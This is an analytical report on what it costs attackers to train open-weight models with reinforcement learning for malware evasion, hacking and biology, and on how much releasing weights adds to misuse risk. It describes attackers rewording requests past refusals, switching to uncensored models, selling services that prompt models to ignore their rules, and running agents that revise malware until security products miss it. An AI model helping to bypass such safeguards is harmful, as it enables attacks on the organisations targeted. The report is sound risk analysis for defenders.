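Training Avery's specialist model cost about $1,350 in rented computing, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Both figures cover only computing. An attacker also needs tasks for the model to practise on and people who can run the training.

The table compares the main studies. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Compute cost | People | Time | Training tasks | Result |
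|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 7 billion | $1,350 | One specialist | About three months | Malware writing, checked by a security product | Evaded the product in about 8% of attempts |
| Wei and colleagues | 32 billion | Under $36 | University-led team | — | 54 practice CTFs, 33 of them solved | Beat the original model at every number of attempts |
| Kong and colleagues | 8 billion | Two H100s, no total | Research team | — | Over 500 expert walkthroughs, then live CTFs | From 1 to 8 of 33 exercises |
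| Muzsai and colleagues | 8 billion | One A100, no total | Three researchers | — | 5,000 generated puzzles | Pass@8 from 0.35 to 0.88 |
| Normann and colleagues | 4 billion | Equal to the savings from about 700 successes | University team | — | Generated break-in scenarios | From 40.8% to 93.3% of runs |
| Du and colleagues | 35 billion | About $1,400 for practice runs, excluding training | University team | — | 260 known software flaws | 12 to 15 points above the untrained planner |
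| Wallace and colleagues, hacking version | About 120 billion | — (assumed budget of seven figures) | Five authors, with help or comments from at least 33 other people | — | 264 CTFs | Change within the margin of error |

The results come from different tests, so the table can't show which project achieved the most per dollar. Only Avery's project has figures for both money and time, and those are incomplete. None of the studies includes salaries or the cost of failed runs.

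Windows Central puts Avery's spending at $1,500 to $1,600, which is $150 to $250 more than the two training stages cost. Repeating the reinforcement stage would have added $1,100, so its total can't include a full repeat. Either the reinforcement stage worked the first time, which would be surprising in a three-month project, or both figures leave out failed attempts.

### Compute: from a thousand dollars to a million

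Renting one H100 processor cost $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Newer processors cost more: $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. H100 prices also vary by measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals but $3.53 for the median advertised rate.

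Avery paid roughly $2.45 an hour in 2025. The same 552 GPU-hours would cost about $1,630 at the late-November price, and between $1,510 and $1,950 at the two October prices. Computing for this kind of project has therefore become slightly more expensive.

But better starting models may reduce the hours needed. 前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Thinking Machines Lab tested its new open model, Inkling 2 Small, on a harmless investment-analysis task. After 75 steps of reinforcement learning, the model matched what the previous version had reached after 200.

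Customers can also pay a company to run the training on its machines. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the price of one such service as $0.44 per million tokens (word fragments) to train an 8-billion-parameter model, with separate charges for reading and generating text. Huynh estimates that for small models, the service costs two to four times as much as doing the same work on rented processors. The estimate comes from the blog of a cloud company, which has an interest in the comparison.

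These prices are all for training small models on short tasks. Training large models on long tasks costs far more, because several factors multiply together.

One reason is the amount of text the model has to read. In a long task, the model runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps dozens of times, and each decision depends on everything before it. If each round adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it every time, the total reading over n rounds is proportional to n(n + 1) ÷ 2. Going from 20 rounds to 51 would then increase the reading from 210 units to 1,326, more than six times as much. Training systems avoid much of this repetition by storing earlier calculations, but these take up memory, so fewer attempts can run at once.

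Larger models also cost more per token. If a small model makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, training on them costs $4.40 at the hosted price above. If a large open model makes 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, generating them would cost $9,360, before any training. That figure uses the $9.36 per million output tokens that the price tracker modelcompare.dev (2026) listed for the long-context version of one such model, double the price of the standard version. The second cost is about 2,000 times the first, though the comparison is rough because the first covers training and the second covers generation.

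Much of the spending on large runs is also wasted. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained large open models on ordinary programming tasks to study efficiency. In one run, they discarded 60% of the attempts they started, mainly because some took much longer than others. In another, the model learned nothing from 55% of the problems because every attempt at them succeeded. The average number of tool calls in that run rose from 20 to 51, and the processors that update the model spent 74% of the time waiting for usable attempts.

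That second run used 256 H200s. At the late-November price, they would cost about $1,760 an hour, which is more than Avery's entire training cost. A budget of $1 million would pay for about 24 days. A more efficient team could do more in that time, but most individuals still couldn't afford long training runs on large models.

### Two kinds of expertise

An attacker needs to know how to train a model and needs to know the harmful field well enough to recognise real success, and few people are good at both.

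Training skill matters most in large projects. Chen and colleagues study AI infrastructure professionally and had help from the developers of the software they used, but they still had many failed runs. Some failed because of faults in the test environments, which produced error messages that were hard to interpret and usually appeared late in the run. When they tried to run 960 attempts at once, some environments took an hour to start because of a limit on their account.

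Hosted services take over some of this work. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), further training used to require an infrastructure team, the customer's own supply of processors, and time spent fixing errors and failed runs. The company sells such a service, so it has a reason to stress how hard this work was. The university teams that used one or two processors had much less infrastructure to manage. A hosted service also gives the company running it a chance to notice misuse and close the attacker's account.

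Even with hosting, an attacker needs knowledge of the harmful field to choose suitable tasks, build the check and examine what the model is doing when its score rises. A machine-learning expert who knows little about malware might train a model for days on files that don't run, while a malware expert might build a perfect check but have no idea why the model isn't improving. Avery could do both jobs, which is probably a large part of why one person could finish the project.

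Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI divided the work. They thank one person for help with the browser training, three for help with fine-tuning and another for designing the hacking tests. They also note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have. This is an important reason to doubt that training could turn a beginner into a serious biological threat, because the beginner would first need an expert to prepare it.

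Commercial developers buy expertise in a similar way. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how software engineers build the training environments, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks and decide what counts as a good result. Their contracts typically last at least three months.

### A supply of checkable tasks

RLVR replaces example answers with problems whose answers a computer can check, but someone still has to supply those problems. They have to suit the model's level and be varied, or the model learns only the few tricks that solve them.

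A large set of tasks can still lack variety. For example, the 5,000 puzzles that Muzsai and colleagues generated were variations on a limited set of types.

Commercial prices give some idea of what good tasks cost. More than 35 companies sell training environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act and receive a score. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of one website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Two hundred would cost about $4 million, though OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

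Programming tasks are cheaper because software can extract them from public code, but the yield is low. One project that Kourabi and Patel describe started with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, just under 5%. DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, on 24,667 programming tasks taken from public code.

An attacker's costs could be lower, because security exercises are often public and a criminal doesn't need a polished product. But a realistic company network is more complicated than a copy of one website, which could raise them. Most of the sellers are small firms with one to three customers, often under exclusive contracts, so an attacker would probably have to build anything unusual themselves.

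OpenAI and Du and colleagues each used about 260 tasks. If an expert needs half a day to build and test one original task, a set that size would take 130 working days, about twice as long as Avery's whole project. Generating tasks automatically would be much faster, but might produce many versions of the same problem.

In biology, the cost of each result is another obstacle. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes several hours of work, whereas a computer can run and score 64 attempts at a programming task for very little money. At $500 each, 10,000 experiments would cost $5 million.

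Even written biology questions take experts time to produce. For one of its tests, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used. The scientists submitted more than 100, and OpenAI kept 52 after checking their quality.

### Does the person or the computer cost more?

OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* describes the three months and roughly $1,500 Avery spent as "fairly steep but not insurmountable". The $1,500 isn't much for a business, but three months is a steep requirement, as a simple estimate shows.

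Avery's pay isn't public, so suppose that a specialist costs $150,000 a year. Three months then cost $37,500, about 28 times the $1,350 of computing. Labour makes up 97% of the total:

labour's share = pay ÷ (pay + compute) = 37,500 ÷ 38,850

The answer depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Labour | Compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 a year for three months | $37,500 | $1,350 | 97% |
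| Pay of $20,000 a year | $5,000 | $1,350 | 79% |
| The work takes two weeks | $5,800 | $1,350 | 81% |
| Ten times the compute, to allow for failed runs | $37,500 | $13,500 | 74% |
| Pay of $20,000 and ten times the compute | $5,000 | $13,500 | 27% |
| One week on 256 H200s | $37,500 | $296,000 | 11% |

For a small specialised model, labour costs more than computing unless pay is low and many runs fail. With Avery's computing bill, the two costs would be equal only if the specialist earned $450 a month. For a large model trained on long tasks, computing costs more than labour, even with a well-paid specialist.

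The last row understates what an attacker would need, because a project of that size would require several people and many more tasks. On the other hand, a criminal who works alone doesn't pay a salary. They would still give up three months they could spend on other crimes or a legitimate job, and someone with both kinds of expertise could earn a good wage.

Doubling the price of processors would add less than 4% to the total in the first row, so a policy that raised that price would hardly affect a project like Avery's. Anything that shortened the three months would have a much larger effect.

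### How much of the work can AI do?

AI agents already do part of this work at the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents help with research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

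As a rough estimate, if Avery's three-month project consisted entirely of tasks lasting two to four hours, and agents completed 46% of them, about seven weeks of work would remain. Agents could save an expert a lot of time without making the project possible for a beginner, since the remaining tasks would tend to be the ones agents couldn't do, and completing them would take almost as much skill as before.

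Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% at writing code to run models and serve them to users. Skill at monitoring would help almost anyone who trains a model. Writing code to run models is close to what large projects find difficult, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model to generate attempts.

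There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker would get the same results. OpenAI's researchers are experts who can describe a task precisely and notice when an agent has done it badly. They also choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI cautions that they may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The company also says humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

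The median OpenAI researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. At the median rate, three months of working days would cost about $150,000, four times the specialist's pay in the estimate above. An attacker training one small model wouldn't need nearly so much, but the success rates come from people who could spend freely on AI.

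A closed model may also refuse to help build a check that scores malware, and its provider may notice the request. But much of the work of training a model, such as fixing a crashed run or speeding up a slow one, is the same whatever the model is for, so asking for help with it needn't reveal a harmful purpose. AI help may therefore reduce the need for machine-learning expertise sooner than it reduces the need for someone who can judge a harmful result.

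Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that this help is spreading. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models improved quickly in METR's tests of skills useful for AI research, and warns that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model by itself. 智东西 reports that it wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes in four hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The smaller model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%.

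A company chose this example, and the task was harmless, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. It still matters because the developer planned to publish the weights of the model doing the training. An attacker who ran that model privately wouldn't have to show a provider what the training was for.

### Three kinds of attacker

A lone criminal can afford the computing for a small specialist model, but not long training runs on large models or any project that depends on laboratory results. Skill is the main obstacle to training a small model, since the criminal would have to understand both model training and the harmful task, or rely on AI for one of them. The task would also have to be narrow, with a check that runs on the criminal's own computers. A skilled malware author could probably manage a project like Avery's with enough time. For nearly everyone else,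 using a model that someone else has trained would be far easier.

An organised criminal group, such as a successful ransomware group, might be able to afford three specialists at $150,000 a year each, or $450,000 in total, plus tens of thousands of dollars for computing. It may also have private malware, testing facilities and experience from earlier attacks that would help it build realistic tasks. But it would have to find machine-learning experts who were willing to work for criminals and whom it could trust. It would also need to expect a better return than it would get by spending the money on ordinary tools or stolen passwords. It would most likely use RLVR for a narrow task that it repeats often, because a modest improvement could then justify the months of work.

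Most criminal groups couldn't match the attacker in OpenAI's study, but a capable state easily could. A state can employ separate experts in training, hacking and biology, and build copies of the systems it wants to attack. It can also pay for the failed runs that the published costs exclude. But even a state can't make cells grow faster or see how a foreign network's defenders will respond, so a large budget helps least where the verifier is slow or inaccessible. States with their own advanced models may have less use for open-weight ones.

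## Are criminals doing this?

Criminals use language models heavily, and some of them use open-weight ones. But none of the cases below involves an attacker who trained a model against a verifier. The evidence differs a lot between four practices:

| Practice | Public evidence of criminal use |
|---|---|
| Using hosted models | Plenty, from attackers' own logs and from the companies that run the models |
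| Using unmodified open models | Clear, mainly from services sold underground |
| Using models with refusals removed | Clear in some cases, but nobody knows how common it is |
| Training for capability against a verifier | No confirmed case in the investigations below |

### Hosted models

Much of what outsiders know comes from attackers' mistakes. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines. Hosted coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs behind. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online and mostly used closed models.

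The models' refusals did little to stop attackers. Talos found that most got what they wanted without any sophisticated tricks. The attackers' own skill mattered much more than the refusals. One beginner, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, but understood little of the code and needed the model to fix it. By then, the model had begun to object. More skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems.

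Talos doesn't say how many attackers it studied. Its sample is also skewed towards careless people who use hosted tools, because a careful attacker with a private model is less likely to leave logs that others can find. Talos acknowledges that some of the people in the sample may have been legitimate security testers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware and kept revising it until it went undetected.

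Of these cases, this one is the closest to Avery's project. The group ran a verifier automatically and repeatedly. But the agents used its verdicts only to decide whether to continue, and Claude's weights never changed. The Princeton team had found that revising after a failure could improve results more than training did, so the group may have lost little by not training a model.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, points out that they don't show how much misuse there is overall, and that Anthropic has an interest in how its products look. A broader Anthropic dataset covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them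 used AI to write malware and other attack tools. Neither the cases nor the dataset covers people Anthropic failed to catch, or anyone using another company's model.

### Open models sold under criminal names

Underground sellers often advertise their own hacking AIs. Several have turned out to be ordinary models with a new system prompt, the instructions that a service adds to every conversation.

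The source code of one such service leaked, and Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports what the security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University found in it. The service ran an open model from the French company Mistral and told it to act like an AI without restrictions. It mostly retold public articles about security. The adverts promised automatic scanning and viruses that change their own code, but the service had neither. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

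Other investigators have found much the same. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, which combined several legitimate models with a long system prompt instructing them to ignore their rules. The Record reports that sellers of newer versions of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, also relied on system prompts. Some versions used Mixtral, an open model, and others used Grok, xAI's hosted model.

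A service marketed to criminals may not run on an open-weight model. Kriminal.ai advertised "no filters, no guardrails", but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that its seller was renting access to hosted models. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix couldn't tell whether another service, DarkGPT, ran a modified local model or passed requests to someone else's.

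Filenames are similarly ambiguous. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that many AI-assisted malware samples had filenames with a DeepSeek prefix. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model are public, but the company also offers its models as a hosted service, so the prefix doesn't show whether the malware's author used downloaded weights or the hosted service.

The leaked service also suggests why sellers don't bother with training. Kommersant reports that such services cost $60 to $700. If each of the 200 customers paid once, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000 for little more than a system prompt. Months of training would have reduced the profit, and many buyers might not have noticed the difference.

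### Models with refusals removed

Uncensored models are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study, identified more than 11,000, which people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing other models. One had over 19 million installs. The researchers found uncensored models in hundreds of malicious applications, including some that generated malicious code.

The total is uncertain because the researchers used machine learning to find most of the models, starting from a small set of labelled examples. The download figures are also weak evidence of criminal use, because many people want an uncensored model for legitimate security work or for erotic role-play, which was one of the uses the study found.

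In a more direct example from the Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the attacker only had to switch to an uncensored one, which worked through the task quickly. In at least one attack, the attacker's AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

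Luciferus may be another example. The security company Sophos described the service in *Devil's advocate?* after finding it on a hacking forum in August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the seller advertised three standard subscriptions for $35 to $75 a month and claimed that the service had its own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify the claim about the model and thought, with low confidence, that the seller had built the service on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

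When Sophos asked Luciferus for malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, the service supplied code, which the researchers didn't run. This evidence comes from a single service and shows more about whether it complies with such requests than about how capable it is. It also doesn't show how the seller removed the refusals. The seller could have trained the model, downloaded someone else's uncensored version or written a system prompt.

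### Training against a verifier

Nothing in these cases indicates that an attacker trained a language model with reinforcement learning. Criminals who do seem to have trained models, or offered to, used examples. HEAL Security reports that in 2023 the maker of the original WormGPT trained an open 6-billion-parameter model on malware code, exploit guides and phishing templates. Luciferus's forum advert offers a private model trained on the buyer's own data. Sophos couldn't verify the advert's claims, and the offer doesn't show that anyone has bought such a model. Anthropic's report also covers illicit distillation, which is another form of training on examples.

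Malware might provide clues, since a specialist like Avery's would produce files that get past security products. The largest relevant study is *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them in data from the company's customers. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers.

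Most of the others were demonstrations, samples that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Unit 42 lists 12 files, eight of which are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that its developers probably wrote partly with a language model. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text.) Palo Alto Networks' products caught all 12 with the methods they use for conventional malware.

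These results are reassuring about AI-written malware in general, at least up to the middle of 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about specialist models. The data from customers' computers cover only one company's customers from December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before Avery gave the Black Hat talk. The selection was broad enough to include programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their filenames, but it could still miss a file that showed no sign of having been written by a model.

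Arctic Wolf found that signature-based antivirus tools, which recognise known malicious code, detected nothing in 39% of its AI-assisted samples when it collected them. This doesn't contradict Palo Alto Networks' finding, because new code often has no signature yet, and Palo Alto Networks' products also watch what a program does. Arctic Wolf could connect only 1.4% of the samples to known attacks or attackers, so it's unclear how many of the undetected files anyone used.

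### Why private training would leave few traces

An attacker who trains an open model privately doesn't need to tell anyone. A company renting out processors may see only that a customer is running them hard, like thousands of other customers. The victim sees the exploit or the malware but not the model that wrote it. The four main investigations would therefore usually miss the training:

| Investigator | What it examined | When it could reveal the training |
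|---|---|---|
| Talos | Logs and files that attackers exposed | If the attacker exposed training files or asked a hosted tool for help |
| Unit 42 | Malware files and customers' security data | Rarely, because a finished file needn't show how a model learned to write it |
| Sophos | An underground service's advert and answers | If the seller described the training truthfully |
| Anthropic | Activity on its own models | If the attacker used Claude for part of the work |

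If the training succeeded, it would be even harder to discover, because researchers can't study a file that nobody has noticed. The people capable of such a project are also probably more careful than those whose logs Talos found.

The lack of a confirmed case is still some evidence that the practice is rare, because criminals can be exposed when they get arrested, quarrel with their partners or leave servers open. If each group training a model this way had a 5% chance of exposure in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none of ten groups would be exposed that year would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 60 groups, it would be below 5%. The 5% is invented, and some groups may have started only recently, but a lack of confirmed cases is more likely if a few secretive groups are doing this than if the practice is widespread.

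### Why most attackers may not bother

Criminals have easier options than training a model. The security company ReliaQuest reviewed discussions on criminal forums and found that most attackers there weren't trying to build their own AI hacking platforms. They preferred to get more out of existing models, which were cheaper, faster and more reliable. A year of Luciferus's most expensive standard subscription costs $900, while a project like Avery's costs nearly $39,000 if the specialist earns a normal salary.

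Some attackers don't pay for AI. Anthropic says suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Open models are free to download, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that they already speed up offensive work for expert users. Attackers who wait a few months will probably be able to download a better model for free.

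Many intrusions don't need a new exploit or unusually stealthy malware either. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* reports that Unit 42 found most intrusions come from weaknesses in how organisations manage logins and from compromised software suppliers. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

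Two attackers in the Talos logs show what old methods can achieve. One had a list of 814 file-sharing programs reachable over the internet, most still using the default password. This attacker had up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency at once, and Talos found no direct evidence that AI helped build the mining tools. The other attacker used AI to turn public research on a known web flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The target list contained 9,180 machines, and the stolen files came from 54 targets, about 0.6% of the list if all 54 were on it.

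A success rate of 0.6% can be good enough for a criminal who doesn't care which targets they breach, though it would be hopeless for a security tester hired to break into one company. The criminal can make up for a mediocre tool by adding targets, which is far easier than training a better model.

Producing exploits is the harmful task best suited to RLVR, but even people who do it may be satisfied with hosted models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's September cases included an operation in which Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce exploits.

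### What a private specialist would offer

The best argument for attackers training their own models is independence, because a provider can cut them off at any time and share what it saw with the police. Cisco Talos similarly warns defenders that a provider's policy change could suddenly break their security work.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models and gives their safeguards part of the credit. If that is right and other companies achieve the same, attackers will find the strongest hosted models less useful and private ones more attractive.

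However, independence is mostly a reason to use an open model, with or without its refusals. An attacker can get that independence by downloading the model, without any training.

The advantage of training is a model tuned to one target, as Avery's was to one security product. This matters most to an attacker who faces the same obstacle repeatedly and can't move on to an easier victim. The Russian group that Anthropic disrupted fits that description quite well. It wanted access to particular governments and drone manufacturers, it had to rebuild its malware whenever a product detected it, and it already had an automatic check. It has also now lost the accounts it used for this work.

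## How much does this add to the risk of releasing weights?

Criminals can already rent closed models and download open ones, so a new open model makes them more dangerous only if it lets them do more than they could before. This added risk is the marginal risk of a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the misuse risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search.

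Kapoor and colleagues assess the added risk in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete.

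In early 2024, they also applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An attacker in the Talos logs has since used an uncensored model to look for flaws in Telegram apps, and whether defenders keep their advantage now depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

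### Comparing models after the same training

An attacker who can improve a new model through training can usually improve an old one too. A fair comparison therefore trains both:

marginal risk = harm possible with the new model after affordable training − harm possible with the best existing alternative after the same training

Suppose that two open models get these invented scores on a test of some harmful skill:

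| Model | As released | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 60 |
| Old | 48 | 59 |

The trained new model scores 12 points higher than the untrained old one (60 − 48), but only 1 point higher than the old model with the same training (60 − 59). The other 11 points come from the training, which an attacker could have given the old model anyway.

Careless comparisons can also make a release look too safe. If the same training had raised the new model to 70 and the old one only to 55, the released versions would still differ by two points, but the marginal risk would be 15 points. This could happen if the new model sometimes solved tasks that the old one never solved, because on those tasks RLVR would have successes to reinforce only in the new model.

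Attackers differ in what they can afford. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't modify the weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. An ordinary user choosing between the two models in the table gains only two points from the new one. But if a professional team publishes its trained version, the same user can download a model that scores 60. So a developer can't dismiss the risk from training just because most attackers couldn't do the training themselves.

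The baseline should also include closed models, to the extent that attackers can misuse them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with poor operational security who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Together, the models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past these by rewording the requests. For that hacker, an open model of similar ability would have added privacy and perhaps a lower price, but not much new capability.

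The subtraction also uses test scores as if they measured harm. One extra point could be trivial, or it could mean that a model now completes attacks that used to fail partway through.

### What OpenAI's comparison left unmeasured

OpenAI's biology comparison resembled the calculation that gives 12 points, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with. If the same training would have improved those models at all, the lead that gpt-oss gained through fine-tuning was smaller than it looked.

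As a partial correction, the researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that seemed to be based on DeepSeek's R1 with a browser, to estimate how much an open model might gain from web access. One of gpt-oss's leads doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The original model scored significantly higher than all three rival open models at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures.

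The researchers compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, a closed model. Their results suggest gpt-oss wasn't very dangerous in absolute terms, but don't show whether it was better or worse at hacking than the open models attackers already had.

### Easy checking helps attackers and developers

When a computer can check whether a harmful task was done correctly, an attacker can use RLVR to make a released model better at it, so tests of the released version understate the risk. But if developers have already used the same kind of check to train the model heavily on similar tasks, an attacker may have little left to gain.

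The main evidence that attackers can make an open-weight model more capable is that the small teams made gains on narrow tasks. The main evidence against this is that OpenAI gave gpt-oss extensive general training and failed to make it much better at hacking.

GLM-5.3, the open model that Z.AI released in August 2026, is evidence for both effects. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that every improvement came from post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of text. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that this meant more reinforcement learning and more synthetic training environments. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploit code had more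 than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI deliberately had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.AI describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company expected. The size of the gain may have surprised the company, but it should have expected this practice to make the model better at hacking.

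A test of GLM-5.2 as released would therefore have missed more than half of the exploitation score that its base model could reach with further training. That supports the worry about attackers. But the base model has about 700 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as Avery's model, and Z.AI trained it with a developer's resources. Few criminals could have done the same, but since August they haven't needed to, because they can download the trained model.

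For general hacking skill, I think the developer's own training now matters more than anything most attackers could add. But an attacker with a good verifier may still gain a lot from training a model on narrow tasks that developers avoid, such as getting files past a particular security product. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3 would be a good test of this view.

### Why biology is different

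Laboratory results in biology are slow to check, so neither attackers nor developers can easily use them for RLVR. Models may still have a lot of practical skill to learn, but there is no easy way to teach it.

Both can still train a model on written questions. But in OpenAI's study, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using a browser.

The marginal risk in biology therefore probably depends less on an attacker's own reinforcement learning than on how much useful knowledge and general skill the developer has put into the model. It's also harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models didn't significantly help people find information for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also pointed out that information might not be the main obstacle.

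### The baseline moves every few months

The best existing alternative changes with every major release. Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones in hacking:

- The UK's AI Security Institute published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
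- Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate in October 2026 by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Open models | Months behind closed models |
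|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. Epoch's index, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. These are the tasks that suit RLVR best, so the index may be a weaker measure of skills that are harder to check, such as staying hidden in a network.

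AISI's results suggest that open models lag further behind closed ones on longer operations. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task on track. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

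Results can also differ a lot between benchmarks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn each of 898 real software flaws into a working exploit within two hours. The open model GLM-5.1 managed four, while the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, managed 120 and 157. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites Z.AI's figure for its newer model, which is 105 out of 869, or about 12%, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5 and less than 1% for GLM-5.1. On this measure, an open model released in August almost matched a leading closed model from April.

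Price is part of the baseline too. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, so all 71 runs might stop at the same step. But low prices make retrying much more attractive when the model can sometimes succeed and failures have no consequences.

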